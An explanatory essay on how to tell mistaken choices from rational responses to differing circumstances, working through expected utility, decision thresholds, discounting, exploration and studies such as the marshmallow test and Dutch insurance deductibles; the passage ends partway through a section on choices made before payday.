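# Telling mistaken choices from rational responses to different circumstances

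## What separates a mistake from a different decision problem?

Two agents (people, firms, computer programs or anything else that makes choices) often choose differently in what looks like the same situation. One of them may have the facts wrong, or may have reasoned badly from the right facts. But both may also have chosen well, because they had different amounts at stake or wanted different things. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have worked on telling these cases apart, and policy often depends on which one applies. For instance, governments justify taxes on sugary drinks partly by arguing that people choose badly by their own standards. That justification fails if buyers know what they are drinking and still think it worthwhile.

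### One menu, two choices

Dutch health insurance is a simple example. Every adult must buy a basic policy, and insurers may not charge sick people more than healthy ones. Each policy has a deductible, the amount a patient pays in a year before the insurer pays anything. In 2015 the compulsory deductible was 375 euros. Customers could raise it to as much as 875 euros, usually in return for a premium about 250 euros lower. Suppose Anna and Bram, two colleagues of the same age, get the same offer from the same insurer. Anna chooses the 875-euro deductible and Bram stays at 375.

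Handel, Kolstad and colleagues (2022), in *The Social Determinants of Choice Quality*, reduce this choice to the probability that a person's medical costs for the year stay below 375 euros. If they do, someone with the high deductible comes out 250 euros ahead. If costs exceed 875 euros, that person pays 500 euros more, less the 250 saved, and ends up 250 behind. The possible gain and loss are equal, so for someone who cares only about the average result, the high deductible is the better choice whenever the probability of costs staying below 375 euros exceeds 0.5.

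The two signed contracts fit several explanations of Bram's choice. He may have a chronic illness that costs thousands of euros every year, in which case the low deductible is right for him and the high one is right for Anna. He may be as healthy as Anna but believe that visits to his family doctor count towards the deductible, which under Dutch law they do not. He may know the rules and his own odds but consider only that 500 is more than 250, without weighing either sum by its probability. Or he may dislike large bills more than Anna does. The contracts are also compatible with Bram being right and Anna wrong, if she has the illness and has underestimated her bills.

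### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem consists of the options an agent has, what each may lead to and how likely, and the limits under which the agent chooses, such as the money at hand. Decision theorists usually draw it as a table. Each row is an act, each column is a state of the world (a condition outside the agent's control), and each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. A number for each outcome, its utility, measures how strongly the agent prefers it. The standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

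EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule of maximizing expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and the walker gets wet, and 10 if it doesn't rain and the walker is dry and unencumbered. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

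### Why a second walker might leave the umbrella at home

A second walker has the same utilities but lives in a drier valley, where the chance of rain is 0.4. For this walker, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 6, compared with 5 for taking it. Both walkers are right. The difference in their behaviour is structural, meaning that each agent's behaviour is right for its own decision problem.

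Wealth can have the same effect as weather. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper could not. The two may value money in the same way. If both measure the value of their total wealth by its logarithm, so each extra ducat matters less than the one before, the ticket is worth buying only for someone who owns more than 49,500 ducats.

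A walker with wrong information can behave exactly like one in the drier valley. A walker in the wet valley who believes an old forecast that put the chance of rain at 0.4 will do the same sum, get the same 6 and leave the umbrella behind. The reasoning contains no error, and the choice goes wrong only because the chance of rain in that valley on that day is not 0.4.

In an error of analysis, by contrast, the agent has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them. A walker might know that the chance of rain is 0.6 but forget to weight the payoffs by their probabilities. She compares the 10 for a dry walk without an umbrella with the 5 for a walk carrying one, and leaves the umbrella at home.

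The remaining possibility is that the walkers have different objectives, so they care about different things or give them different weights. Suppose the second walker minds getting wet less, and assigns 8 to a free, dry walk, 4 to an encumbered one and 2 to getting wet. This walker ranks the outcomes in the same order as the first, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the best act changes. Different objectives are distinct from errors, because each walker picks the best act given his or her own objectives, and from structural differences, because the options, the weather and the odds are the same for both. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, makes the related point that expected utility theory, as philosophers often read it, is about taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Someone who thinks that certain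 ends are irrational in themselves needs a further theory to support that claim.

Differences in objectives cannot explain every choice. If Bram has a 0.9 chance of a cheap year, keeping the low deductible is right for him only when losing 250 euros matters at least nine times as much to him as gaining 250. Even at what Handel and colleagues regard as a very high level of risk aversion, the loss would matter only about 1.3 times as much, which raises the break-even probability from 0.5 to 0.56. A change in circumstances can raise it further, to 0.78 with the same risk aversion if falling ill would also cost Bram 1,000 euros of income. That is still below 0.9, so error is the more likely explanation for someone this healthy. If the chance of a cheap year were 0.53, a modest difference in risk aversion would be enough to explain the choice.

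### A formal version

The economists Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, put these ideas into compact notation. An agent with information I should choose the option x, from the set of available options X, that maximises

u(F(· | x, I))

F is the probability distribution over the consequences of choosing x, given what the agent knows, and u ranks such distributions by the agent's objectives. Anna and Bram face structurally different problems if their X or F differs, and they have different objectives if their u differs.

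The same notation shows where a decision can go wrong. The agent may act as though the set of options were Z when it is X, as Bram would if he had never noticed that he could change his deductible. Or the agent may act as though the consequences followed G when they follow F, as Bram does if he thinks that family doctor visits count. Bernheim and colleagues call both of these characterization failures. A characterization failure can be an error of information or an error of analysis, since a wrong G can come from a false belief about the rules or from bad arithmetic on the correct rules. An agent may also understand the options and consequences but still fail to pick the best option, for example by considering only two of the six deductibles on offer. This is an optimization failure, a kind of error of analysis, and it is harder for an outsider to detect because the agent's beliefs are correct.

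In principle, the agent could also pursue the wrong objective, v instead of u. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove such a failure. Suppose a critic claims that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. The critic might show that the drinkers care about their health but never think of it when they buy, that they hold false beliefs about the risks, or that they don't grasp how those risks affect the length and quality of their lives. Each of these would be good evidence that they drink too much, but it would be evidence that they misunderstand the consequences, which is a wrong G. If a drinker knows all the consequences and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, the critic has no further fact to point to. Whether one could still condemn the choice by some outside standard is a separate dispute.

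Bernheim and colleagues also speak of "improvable" choices rather than mistakes. A choice is improvable if a planner with the agent's information and objectives, but perfect reasoning, would have chosen differently. The term covers all mistakes, as well as some choices that are not mistakes. If working out the exact answer takes more effort than it is worth, a person who uses a rough shortcut has done nothing wrong, even though the planner would do better.

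It also matters whether one is judging the choice or the reasoning behind it. Suppose Bram really is chronically ill, and keeps the low deductible only because he mistakenly thinks his family doctor's bills count towards it. Only his reasoning is improvable, since the low deductible is already the right option for him.

### Bad luck and poor evidence

Whether a choice was a mistake depends on what the person could know when choosing (the ex ante judgment), not on what happened afterwards (the ex post judgment). Suppose Anna has a nine-in-ten chance of a year with low medical costs, takes the high deductible and then breaks her leg. She ends the year 250 euros worse off than Bram, so she would have done better to copy him. Her choice was still right given what she could know, and she would be right to make it again if her odds had not changed.

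People tend to judge a decision partly by its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and monetary gambles to participants, along with how each had turned out, and asked them to rate the thinking behind the decision. Participants gave better ratings when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the same bias. Someone who sorts choices into mistakes and reasonable responses after seeing the results will therefore tend to count some bad luck as a mistake.

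A person can choose badly because of a false belief without being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of someone who believes that a bottle holds water when it holds petrol. This person has a subjective reason to drink, which is a reason that applies to the circumstances as he or she understands them, but has no such reason in the actual circumstances. Better information would improve the choice. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* points out that in many standard cases of irrationality, a person's states of mind don't fit together, as when someone believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. The beliefs and desires of the person with the bottle do fit together.

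Not every error of information makes a choice improvable in the technical sense, because the imagined planner has no more information than the agent. If Bram once read the rule about family doctors and now misremembers it, a planner with his information would choose differently. But if Anna has an illness that no doctor has yet found, the planner would also expect a year of low medical costs and take the high deductible.

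### The swap test

One way to sort the explanations is to imagine Anna in Bram's exact situation, with his information, and ask whether she would still choose differently from him. If she would not, the difference came from his circumstances or his beliefs. To separate these, one can first give her his health and finances but let her keep her own knowledge of the rules. If she now picks the low deductible, the difference was structural. If she switches only after acquiring his false belief about doctors' visits, it was an error of information. If she still prefers the high deductible with both his circumstances and his beliefs, the two must differ in their objectives or in how they reason, and the thought experiment does not show which.

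A partial swap occasionally happens in real life. Handel and colleagues followed people who changed employers, and estimated that a 10% rise in the number of co-workers with a high deductible led to a 1.4% rise in take-up among newcomers. Take-up rose by 1.7% among healthy newcomers but fell by 0.5% among those who were predictably sick. New colleagues do not change anyone's medical bills, so newcomers most likely learned from them or began to pay attention. Simple imitation would have pushed the sick towards the high deductible as well. Still, a new job can also change a person's pay and job security, so some of the change in take-up could be a response to these different circumstances.

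Agreement after a swap doesn't prove that either person chose well, since both may make the same error. In 2015 about 91% of Dutch adults kept the compulsory deductible, so two picked at random would probably agree with or without a swap. Yet Handel and colleagues calculate that about 60% of consumers would have been better off with a higher deductible, and even in the healthiest group only 17% took the 875-euro option.

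The hardest part of the test is deciding what counts as the "exact situation". Thoma discusses a rule from the philosopher James Joyce that a description of an outcome is incomplete if adding some circumstance would change how much the agent prefers it. Applied strictly, the rule makes Bram's savings, his job security and perhaps how he feels when a bill arrives part of his situation. Anna would then have to imagine sharing so many of Bram's characteristics that she would be bound to agree with him, and a difference in their objectives would be counted as a difference in their circumstances.

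Describing outcomes finely enough can also make almost any pattern of choice count as consistent. For example, someone who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c seems inconsistent, unless "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" count as different outcomes. To limit such redescription, the philosopher John Broome adds requirements of indifference, under which certain differences between outcomes cannot rationally matter to anyone. An observer who runs the swap test needs such a rule to decide which of Bram's circumstances Anna should take on.

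## When do stakes, time horizons and opportunities justify different choices?

Three features of a situation nearly always belong in the swap test, whatever rule an observer adopts for it. The stakes are what an agent gains or loses from each outcome. The time horizon is how long the agent has to collect the results of a choice. The opportunities are the other things the agent could do with its money or time. A change in any of them can reverse the right choice, even for agents who have the same objectives and reason without error. The calculations below assume such agents, so any difference between them is structural.

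### The cost of each kind of error

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease, with no further tests to run. The doctor can go wrong by treating a healthy patient (a false alarm) or by leaving a sick one untreated (a miss). Let p be the probability of disease. A false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs k, each compared with the right decision for that patient. Treating then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and not treating has an expected cost of kp. Treatment is better when

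kp > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(1 + k)

The decision threshold is the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It equals 1/(1 + k) when a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, as in the Dutch deductible example, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad.

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived this threshold for medical treatment in 1975. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they extended the method to cases where the doctor can also order a test, with one threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a numerical example of the simpler choice between treating and not treating. A sick patient suffers 95 units of harm if untreated and 15 if treated, while a healthy patient suffers 5 if treated and none if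 left alone. A miss therefore does 80 units more harm than the right decision and a false alarm does 5 more, so k is 16 and the threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. A doctor who treats patients with a 10% risk will treat nine healthy people for every sick one, and will be right to do so. If the same treatment at another hospital has complications that add 15 units of harm for everyone treated, a miss there does only 65 more and a false alarm does 20 more. The threshold rises to about 24%, so doctors there should not treat a patient with a 10% risk.

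The threshold can also move because people want different things. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, consider patients who have had a blood clot and must decide whether to keep taking blood thinners, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Suppose the drug prevents 80% of new clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. Someone who minds a bleed as much as a clot should take it if the risk of another clot exceeds 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%, while someone who minds a bleed twice as much should take it only if that risk exceeds 5%. Someone who knows only that two patients have different thresholds cannot tell whether they differ in their risk of bleeding or in how much they mind it.

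### One coin at different levels of wealth

Consider a fair coin that wins 110 dollars or loses 100. On average it gains 5 dollars. An agent who values total wealth w by its logarithm, as in Bernoulli's example of the rich man and the pauper, should accept the bet if

½ ln(w + 110) + ½ ln(w − 100) > ln w

Multiplying by two and removing the logarithms gives (w + 110)(w − 100) > w², which simplifies to 10w > 11,000. The agent should refuse the coin flip if it has less than 1,100 dollars and accept if it has more, because 100 dollars is a larger share of a poorer agent's wealth, and a proportional loss lowers the logarithm more than an equal proportional gain raises it.

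Wealth explains some refusals of favorable bets, but not all. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth exceeded 10 million dollars. In the survey, 71% turned down a hypothetical coin flip that would win them 550 dollars or lose them 500. Anyone with logarithmic utility and more than 5,500 dollars should accept that bet.

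Even a far stronger dislike of risk than the logarithm implies doesn't explain the clients' choices if they maximise the expected utility of wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if such a person refuses a coin toss that wins 110 dollars or loses 100 at every level of wealth below 300,000 dollars, then with less than 290,000 dollars that person must also refuse an even chance of losing 2,000 dollars or winning 12 million.

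Mu and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on expected utility. Most people's wealth already fluctuates for other reasons, such as the stock market. Whatever target a person sets for her final wealth, winning the 110/100 coin flip lifts her over it if she would otherwise have fallen short by up to 110 dollars, and losing puts her below it if she would otherwise have cleared it by less than 100. When her wealth is uncertain enough, she is more likely to land in the 110-dollar band below the target than in the 100-dollar band above it. The bet then improves her chance of reaching every possible target, so she should take it if she prefers more money to less. For two common probability distributions, Mu and colleagues calculate that fluctuations with a standard deviation of roughly 1,600 to 2,000 dollars are enough. For an investor with 100,000 dollars in a US stock index fund, the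 standard deviation over a year is about 15,000 dollars.

People who still refuse are probably judging the coin flip separately from the rest of their finances, which economists call narrow framing. For a multimillionaire, this looks like an error of analysis, though an answer to a survey question about an imaginary coin flip is weak evidence of what the same person would do with a real one.

### How many rounds are left

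Imagine a game in which a familiar option pays 0.8 every round. An untried option pays either 1 every round or 0 every round, with equal probability, and a single trial reveals which. With n rounds left, staying with the familiar option pays 0.8n. An agent who tries the new one expects 0.5 in the first round. After that, the agent keeps the new option if it pays 1 and goes back to 0.8 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.9 in each remaining round. Trying is better when

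0.5 + 0.9(n − 1) > 0.8n

which holds only if n is greater than 4. With exactly four rounds left, both plans pay 3.2. With ten, trying pays 8.6 on average and staying pays 8. There is no reason to postpone the trial, because a later one leaves fewer rounds in which to use the result. A newcomer who tries the unfamiliar option and a player about to leave who doesn't can therefore both be right, although in the round when they choose, the newcomer expects to earn 0.3 less.

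People do respond to the horizon in this direction. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than a million trials by 1,392 people in a game with two slot machines. Each game began with four compulsory plays, which controlled what participants knew about the machines, followed by either one free choice or six. When participants had six free choices, they were more likely to use the first to pick the machine they had seen less often. They also chose less predictably. A simple statistical model correctly predicted 73% of first free choices in games with six, compared with 81% in games with only one. The gap was almost the same with neural networks, which can detect much more complicated patterns.

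People choosing between two machines picked the worse-looking one more often when they had more choices ahead. These choices need not be mistakes, because an occasional random choice is an easy way to find out whether the other machine is better, and that information is worth more early on. In the longer games, choices also became more predictable as the end approached, as one would expect if the randomness served exploration. But even the last choice was harder to predict than the only choice in a short game, so the number of choices left does not fully explain the randomness.

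### Promises that may fail

A promised reward is also more likely to disappear during a longer wait. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may arrive and eat them all. If the crows have a constant chance λ of arriving per unit of time (a constant hazard rate), the berries survive until time t with probability e^(−λt). The bird should value them today at their full worth multiplied by that probability. It will then seem impatient, even if it cares as much about food next week as about food now.

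Usually nobody knows the hazard rate. Suppose the agent considers low rates likelier than high ones, with probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has an average of k. The chance that the reward survives until t is then an average over all the possible rates:

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

Peter Sozou published this result in 1998. The curve is a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, because a promise that has lasted a long time probably has a low hazard. Many experiments have found that a hyperbola fits people's choices between earlier and later rewards better than an exponential curve, according to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016).

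An agent that discounts hyperbolically can seem inconsistent without making an error, when its choices all follow from the same uncertainty about whether the money will arrive. Suppose such an agent has a discount parameter k of 0.1 per month. It values 108 euros due in a month at 98 euros today, so it prefers 100 euros at once. It values 100 euros due in twelve months at about 45 and 108 euros due in thirteen months at about 47, so it chooses to wait for the larger payment. An agent that discounts at a constant rate would choose the earlier payment both times or the later payment both times.

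Sozou's argument does not cover people who change their minds as the date approaches. Suppose the agent chooses the 108, and a year later both promises are still good. Because the promises have survived that long, the agent should lower the average estimate of the monthly hazard from 0.1 to about 0.045. The 108 due in another month is now worth 103, so the agent should keep waiting. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore conclude that Sozou's model cannot explain someone who plans in February to do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April, then in late March puts it off until 15 April, when it will take eight hours.

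Dasgupta and Maskin offer a different structural explanation, based on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can watch either raspberries worth 10, due in five days, or blackberries worth 14, due in ten. Crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 a day, and each bush has a 5% chance per day of ripening early. At the start the blackberries are worth 7.0 and the raspberries 6.5. After four days with no ripe fruit and no crows, the blackberries have lost much of their chance of ripening early, and the raspberries are only a day away. The blackberries are now worth about 8.8 and the raspberries about 9.1, so a bird that can choose again should switch. An urge to switch that evolved in such conditions can still mislead an animal or person when the dates are fixed. Dasgupta and Maskin note that pigeons in experiments learn to commit themselves to the later reward, and that people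 put their holiday savings into accounts they can't easily draw on.

People's expectations fit Sozou's account at least roughly. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, asked people to estimate their chances of receiving rewards after various delays. Story and colleagues report that these estimates fell hyperbolically, and that people whose estimates fell faster also discounted delayed rewards more. A child who has good reason to doubt that an adult will return with a promised sweet is right to eat the one on the table. But if a person expects broken promises where everyone keeps them, their impatience rests on a mistaken belief.

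### Credit, queues and an empty stomach

Suppose someone reliable offers Anna and Bram each 100 euros now or 110 in a month. Anna can borrow from her bank at 2% a month. She should take the 110 even if she wants to spend 100 today, because she can borrow the 100, repay 102 and keep 8. Bram owes money to a lender who charges 20% a month. If he takes the 100 and pays off part of his debt, he will owe 120 less in a month, which is better than receiving 110. The two have the same objectives, but the right choice for each depends on whether their interest rate is above or below 10% a month.

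A third person may have no debts, no savings and no one willing to lend to her. She can't decide by looking at interest rates, so she has to compare how much 100 euros would help her this month with how much 110 would help next month. If her rent is due tomorrow, she should take the 100.

Story and colleagues cite studies in which people with credit card debt or low incomes discounted future money more steeply. People in Bram's position should also prefer money now, so these findings don't show that impatience got them into debt. Nor can we identify the cause from the shape of the discount curve, because several structural causes produce the same shape. For instance, an agent who can invest money at simple interest k should value a payment after a delay t at 1/(1 + kt) of its size. This is the same as Sozou's formula, but it applies here even if every promised payment arrives.

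Differences in the value of time can justify different choices, just as differences in money can. Story and colleagues describe a lawyer who is paid by the hour on weekdays and can either queue for a good lunch or buy a duller sandwich at once. On a Tuesday, queueing takes up time the lawyer could bill for, so the lawyer should buy the sandwich. On a Saturday, the lawyer loses no pay by queueing and may sensibly wait.

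Hunger can make gambling the right choice. For example, a small bird might have time for one more feed before a cold night. One patch always yields three seeds, and another yields none or six with equal probability. A bird that needs two more seeds to survive until morning should choose the safe patch, because it would die half the time at the other. A bird that needs five should choose the risky patch, where it has an even chance of surviving, because it would certainly die at the safe one. Under what biologists call the energy budget rule, an animal should avoid risk if it is on course to meet its needs and seek risk if it is on course to fall short.

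The rule grew out of an experiment in which Caraco and colleagues gave yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, a choice between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. The birds preferred the fixed number when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a later refinement by Lim and colleagues, in which the preference for or against risk fades when need is very high or very low. This is because, in the example above, the choice of patch makes no difference to a bird that needs seven seeds, which will die at either, or to one that needs none, which will live at either.

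According to *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, an extensive literature of later tests offers only weak support for the rule as a description of animals in general. The calculation is still correct for an animal whose survival depends on reaching a fixed amount by a deadline, but many animals may not be in that position, or may not respond to it.

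### Prices and incomes before tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) turned this way of thinking into a general research programme. They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". On this view, when two people behave differently, an economist should keep looking for a difference in their incomes or the prices they face, rather than conclude that their tastes differ.

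The prices they had in mind include more than shop prices. In their theory, households use goods, time and skill to produce what they really want, such as good health or the enjoyment of music. Each of these has a "shadow price", which is what the household must give up to produce a little more of it. Someone who has listened to a lot of classical music has learned how to listen, so she gets more enjoyment from each further hour. This lowers her shadow price of musical enjoyment, so she consumes more of it than a beginner with the same underlying tastes.

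When an economy changes permanently, young people usually adapt more than old ones. Stigler and Becker explained older people's conservatism by pointing out that new skills take time to bring benefits and that older people have fewer years left in which to enjoy them. A common alternative explanation is that the young are more easily tempted by novelty.

Buying from the same shop out of habit can be a rational response to the time it takes to compare prices. Suppose a full comparison takes time worth 10 euros, a product costs 5 euros, and the deal a shopper has found falls another 1% behind the best available with each purchase. One formula implies that she should compare prices only once every 20 purchases. Between comparisons, she will sometimes pay more than the lowest available price without having made a mistake.

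Stigler and Becker acknowledged that nobody can prove their thesis directly, but defended it as a research strategy. They argued that an appeal to tastes can fit any behaviour, while an explanation based on prices has to obey the laws of demand, under which people buy less of something when it becomes more expensive. The 1985 essay *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* replies that tastes are hard to study but that economics cannot do without them, because tastes and expectations together determine choices.

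Stigler and Becker's approach also hides some of households' errors. They treated advertising as lowering a product's shadow price, because it leads a household to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more out of each unit. If the belief is false, the household has made an error of information, and describing that error as a lower price does not make the purchase a good one.

A broader objection is that an observer can adjust unseen circumstances as freely as unseen tastes to explain a choice. For example, an observer can justify anyone who refuses the 110/100 coin bet by supposing that the person suspects a trick. Someone who cares only about the average result should refuse if they think the chance of winning is below 47.6%, and the observer can't see what they think. Whitmeyer (2024) generalises this point in *Calibrating the Subjective* by letting the probabilities be the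 agent's own judgments and the value of money depend on the state of the world. A person can then refuse small bets and maximise expected utility without having to refuse the enormous bets in Rabin's argument. The result is mathematically sound, but it means that an observer can learn very little from a refusal unless something else establishes the person's beliefs and circumstances.

### What each explanation predicts

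A structural explanation is more useful when it also implies how the agent would choose if the circumstances changed. If one doctor treats more patients than another only because missed cases have worse consequences at her hospital, she should have more false alarms but fewer misses among similar patients. A doctor who is worse at recognising the disease can have more of both errors. If the first two doctors swapped hospitals, their thresholds for treatment should swap too.

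A person who refuses the coin bet because they are poor should accept it after inheriting enough money, while someone who considers the bet in isolation may keep refusing. Similarly, a player who explores because many rounds remain should stop near the end and start again if the organisers extend the game. A player who has misunderstood the payoffs has no reason to change then, but should change when someone explains the rules.

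Making a delayed reward more secure can help show why someone is impatient for it. If they doubt they will be paid, having a trusted third party hold the money should make them more patient. If they are impatient because of an expensive debt, this guarantee should make little difference, but a cheaper loan should make a large one. Neither change should have much effect on someone who gives too little thought to next month.

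If animals take more risks because they are hungry, feeding them should make them more cautious. The difference may also disappear without intervention. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* explains that a hungry animal that takes more risks to feed can build up its reserves and become as cautious as the others. But the same review describes a model of two animals foraging together in which the hungrier one always leaves shelter first and stays hungrier. A lasting difference in risk-taking is therefore not necessarily a difference in character.

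Changing a choice in the right direction does not prove that the new choice is right. A doctor whose treatment threshold should be 6% might lower it from 40% to 30% when misses become more costly, and would still leave many patients untreated who should be treated. Checking the exact point at which the agent switches is a stricter test, but the observer has to know the agent's objectives to calculate where that point should be. Someone more averse to risk than logarithmic utility implies should still refuse the 110/100 coin bet even if they have somewhat more than 1,100 dollars.

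## What turns up when seemingly irrational behaviour is re-examined?

Researchers have revised the standard explanations of several well-known behaviours. Some children and poor adults who seemed to lack self-control had good reason to doubt a promise or needed cash at once. Shoppers and employees who seemed to be following their tastes had often misunderstood what they were buying. Economists studying why many African farmers don't use fertiliser or improved seed have found evidence of both mistakes and rational responses to circumstances.

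### Children who stop waiting

In the marshmallow task, an adult gives a young child one marshmallow and promises a second if the first is still there when the adult returns. Walter Mischel and other psychologists began these studies at Stanford in the late 1960s. Children who waited longer went on to score higher on US college admission tests and, according to their parents, to have better social skills, so many people treated the task as a measure of self-control.

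But waiting makes sense only if the adult is likely to bring the second marshmallow. In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested whether children take this into account. They randomly assigned 28 children aged three to five to two groups of 14. Each child first did an art project, during which an adult twice offered a choice between poor materials now and better ones after a wait. The poor materials came in packaging that was very hard to open, so every child waited the full two and a half minutes both times. In one group the adult returned with the art supplies and stickers she had promised, while in the other she came back empty-handed and apologised.

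The same adult then ran the marshmallow task. Children who had seen her keep her promises waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds for the others. Nine of the 14 children in the first group waited the full 15 minutes, but only one in the second group did. In earlier studies, children who had no such evidence about the adult waited about six minutes on average.

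Because the children were assigned to adults at random, the groups should have had similar self-control on arrival. The broken promises could still have changed more than the children's expectations, for example by putting them in a bad mood. Kidd and colleagues compared how much the children in each group smiled and fidgeted at the start of the wait, and how content they looked, and found no systematic difference.

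With so few children, the size of the effect is uncertain. Aslin had expected a gap of "maybe a minute or so", according to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (Pesch and Koenig, 2018) reports a larger experiment, with 75 children aged three and four, that found a smaller gap. Children with a reliable adult waited 12.2 minutes on average, and 72% lasted the full 15. Those whose adult had broken two promises waited 8.9 minutes on average, and 40% lasted the full 15. In a third group, the adult announced she was keeping the best supplies for herself, then brought the child a different set. These children waited only 6.6 minutes, although they had received something.

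Some children may have stopped waiting because they no longer cared to do as the adult asked, whatever they expected about the second marshmallow. Pesch and Koenig also asked the children to divide paper coins between the adult and a stranger. Children with the reliable adult gave her the larger share in 72% of rounds, compared with about 50% in the other two groups. Whether she keeps promises about marshmallows has no obvious bearing on how many coins she should get, so the children were probably also responding to how she had treated them.

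The experiments weaken the inference that a child who waits only a short time has poor self-control. A child whose family keeps its promises has more reason to wait, and may also do better at school for other reasons. But the experiments do not show that self-control is unimportant. In the larger one, four-year-olds waited about three minutes longer than three-year-olds, and Kidd and colleagues did not claim that beliefs explain all the variation.

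Later studies of the link with achievement fit this more cautious reading. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* focused on children whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute of waiting at age four predicted achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15. That correlation was half as large as in the original studies, and it shrank by two thirds after controlling for other differences between the children, such as family background. *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions* re-analysed the data following a plan registered in advance. It found significant links between waiting and three of five later outcomes when it used the original studies' approach. Waiting does predict some later outcomes, but these correlations don't show how much of the link is due to self-control.

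### Giving up as part of a good plan

Many children offered a second marshmallow for waiting hold out for several minutes and then eat the first. If they know that the adult will return after exactly 15 minutes, this is hard to justify, because the remaining wait keeps getting shorter and should still be worthwhile if it was at the start. But the children usually don't know how long they will have to wait. McGuire and Kable (2013), in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, argue that the best plan may then be to wait for a while and give up if the adult hasn't returned.

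Suppose the adult will be away for 2 minutes with probability 0.8 and for 60 minutes with probability 0.2, and a second marshmallow is worth 20 minutes of waiting to the child. The average wait is 13.6 minutes, so a child who always waits for the adult gains an average of 20 − 13.6 = 6.4 minutes' worth. A child who waits 2 minutes and then eats gains an average of 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14. If the adult isn't back after 2 minutes, another 58 remain, which is more than the second marshmallow is worth. The child should then eat the first one, even though the child's preferences haven't changed.

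Real delays are rarely divided so neatly, but the same reasoning applies whenever a few waits are much longer than the rest. McGuire and Kable asked people to predict remaining delays in several situations, and the predictions grew longer as the time already spent waiting increased. Because they asked about expectations directly, their evidence did not come from the behaviour they wanted to explain. They also built a model on this basis that can account for differences between children in the marshmallow task, though its fit does not prove that four-year-olds form such expectations.

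An experimenter who sets the delays can calculate the best time to give up and so identify actual mistakes. *When to quit* describes a game in which players did best to wait no more than three seconds for a reward before moving on. Two groups of players with depression, one of which had attempted suicide, waited significantly longer than the comparison group, by roughly two to three seconds. In another version of the game, in which players did best to wait a long time, adults with major depression were less willing to wait than other people. Neither patience nor impatience explains both results. The more likely problem is difficulty adjusting to how long it is worth waiting, although the two versions had different participants.

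### Choices just before payday

Someone who can't borrow may be right to take a smaller sum today over a larger one later, but a shortage of money might also make people worse at planning. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, tried to separate these possibilities. They recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes of 40,000 dollars or less and randomly assigned them to answer a survey shortly before or shortly after payday. The typical bank balance was about a third lower in the group surveyed before payday.

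About a thousand of the participants divided $500 between an earlier and a later payment, with interest on the later one. The earlier payment would go out either the same day or in four weeks. Making the earlier payment immediate raised the amount people chose to receive early by $10.60 more before payday than after. On its own, this result suggests that people lose some self-control when short of money.

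Participants also chose between completing a short survey soon and a longer one a month later. Both groups were more inclined to put off the work when the first deadline was 5 days away than when it was 90 days away, but the group surveyed before payday showed no more of this tendency than the other group. In the other group, the nearer deadline raised the implied discount rate by 9 percentage points a month. Any extra increase in the group surveyed before payday was at most about 2 points, at the 95% confidence level.

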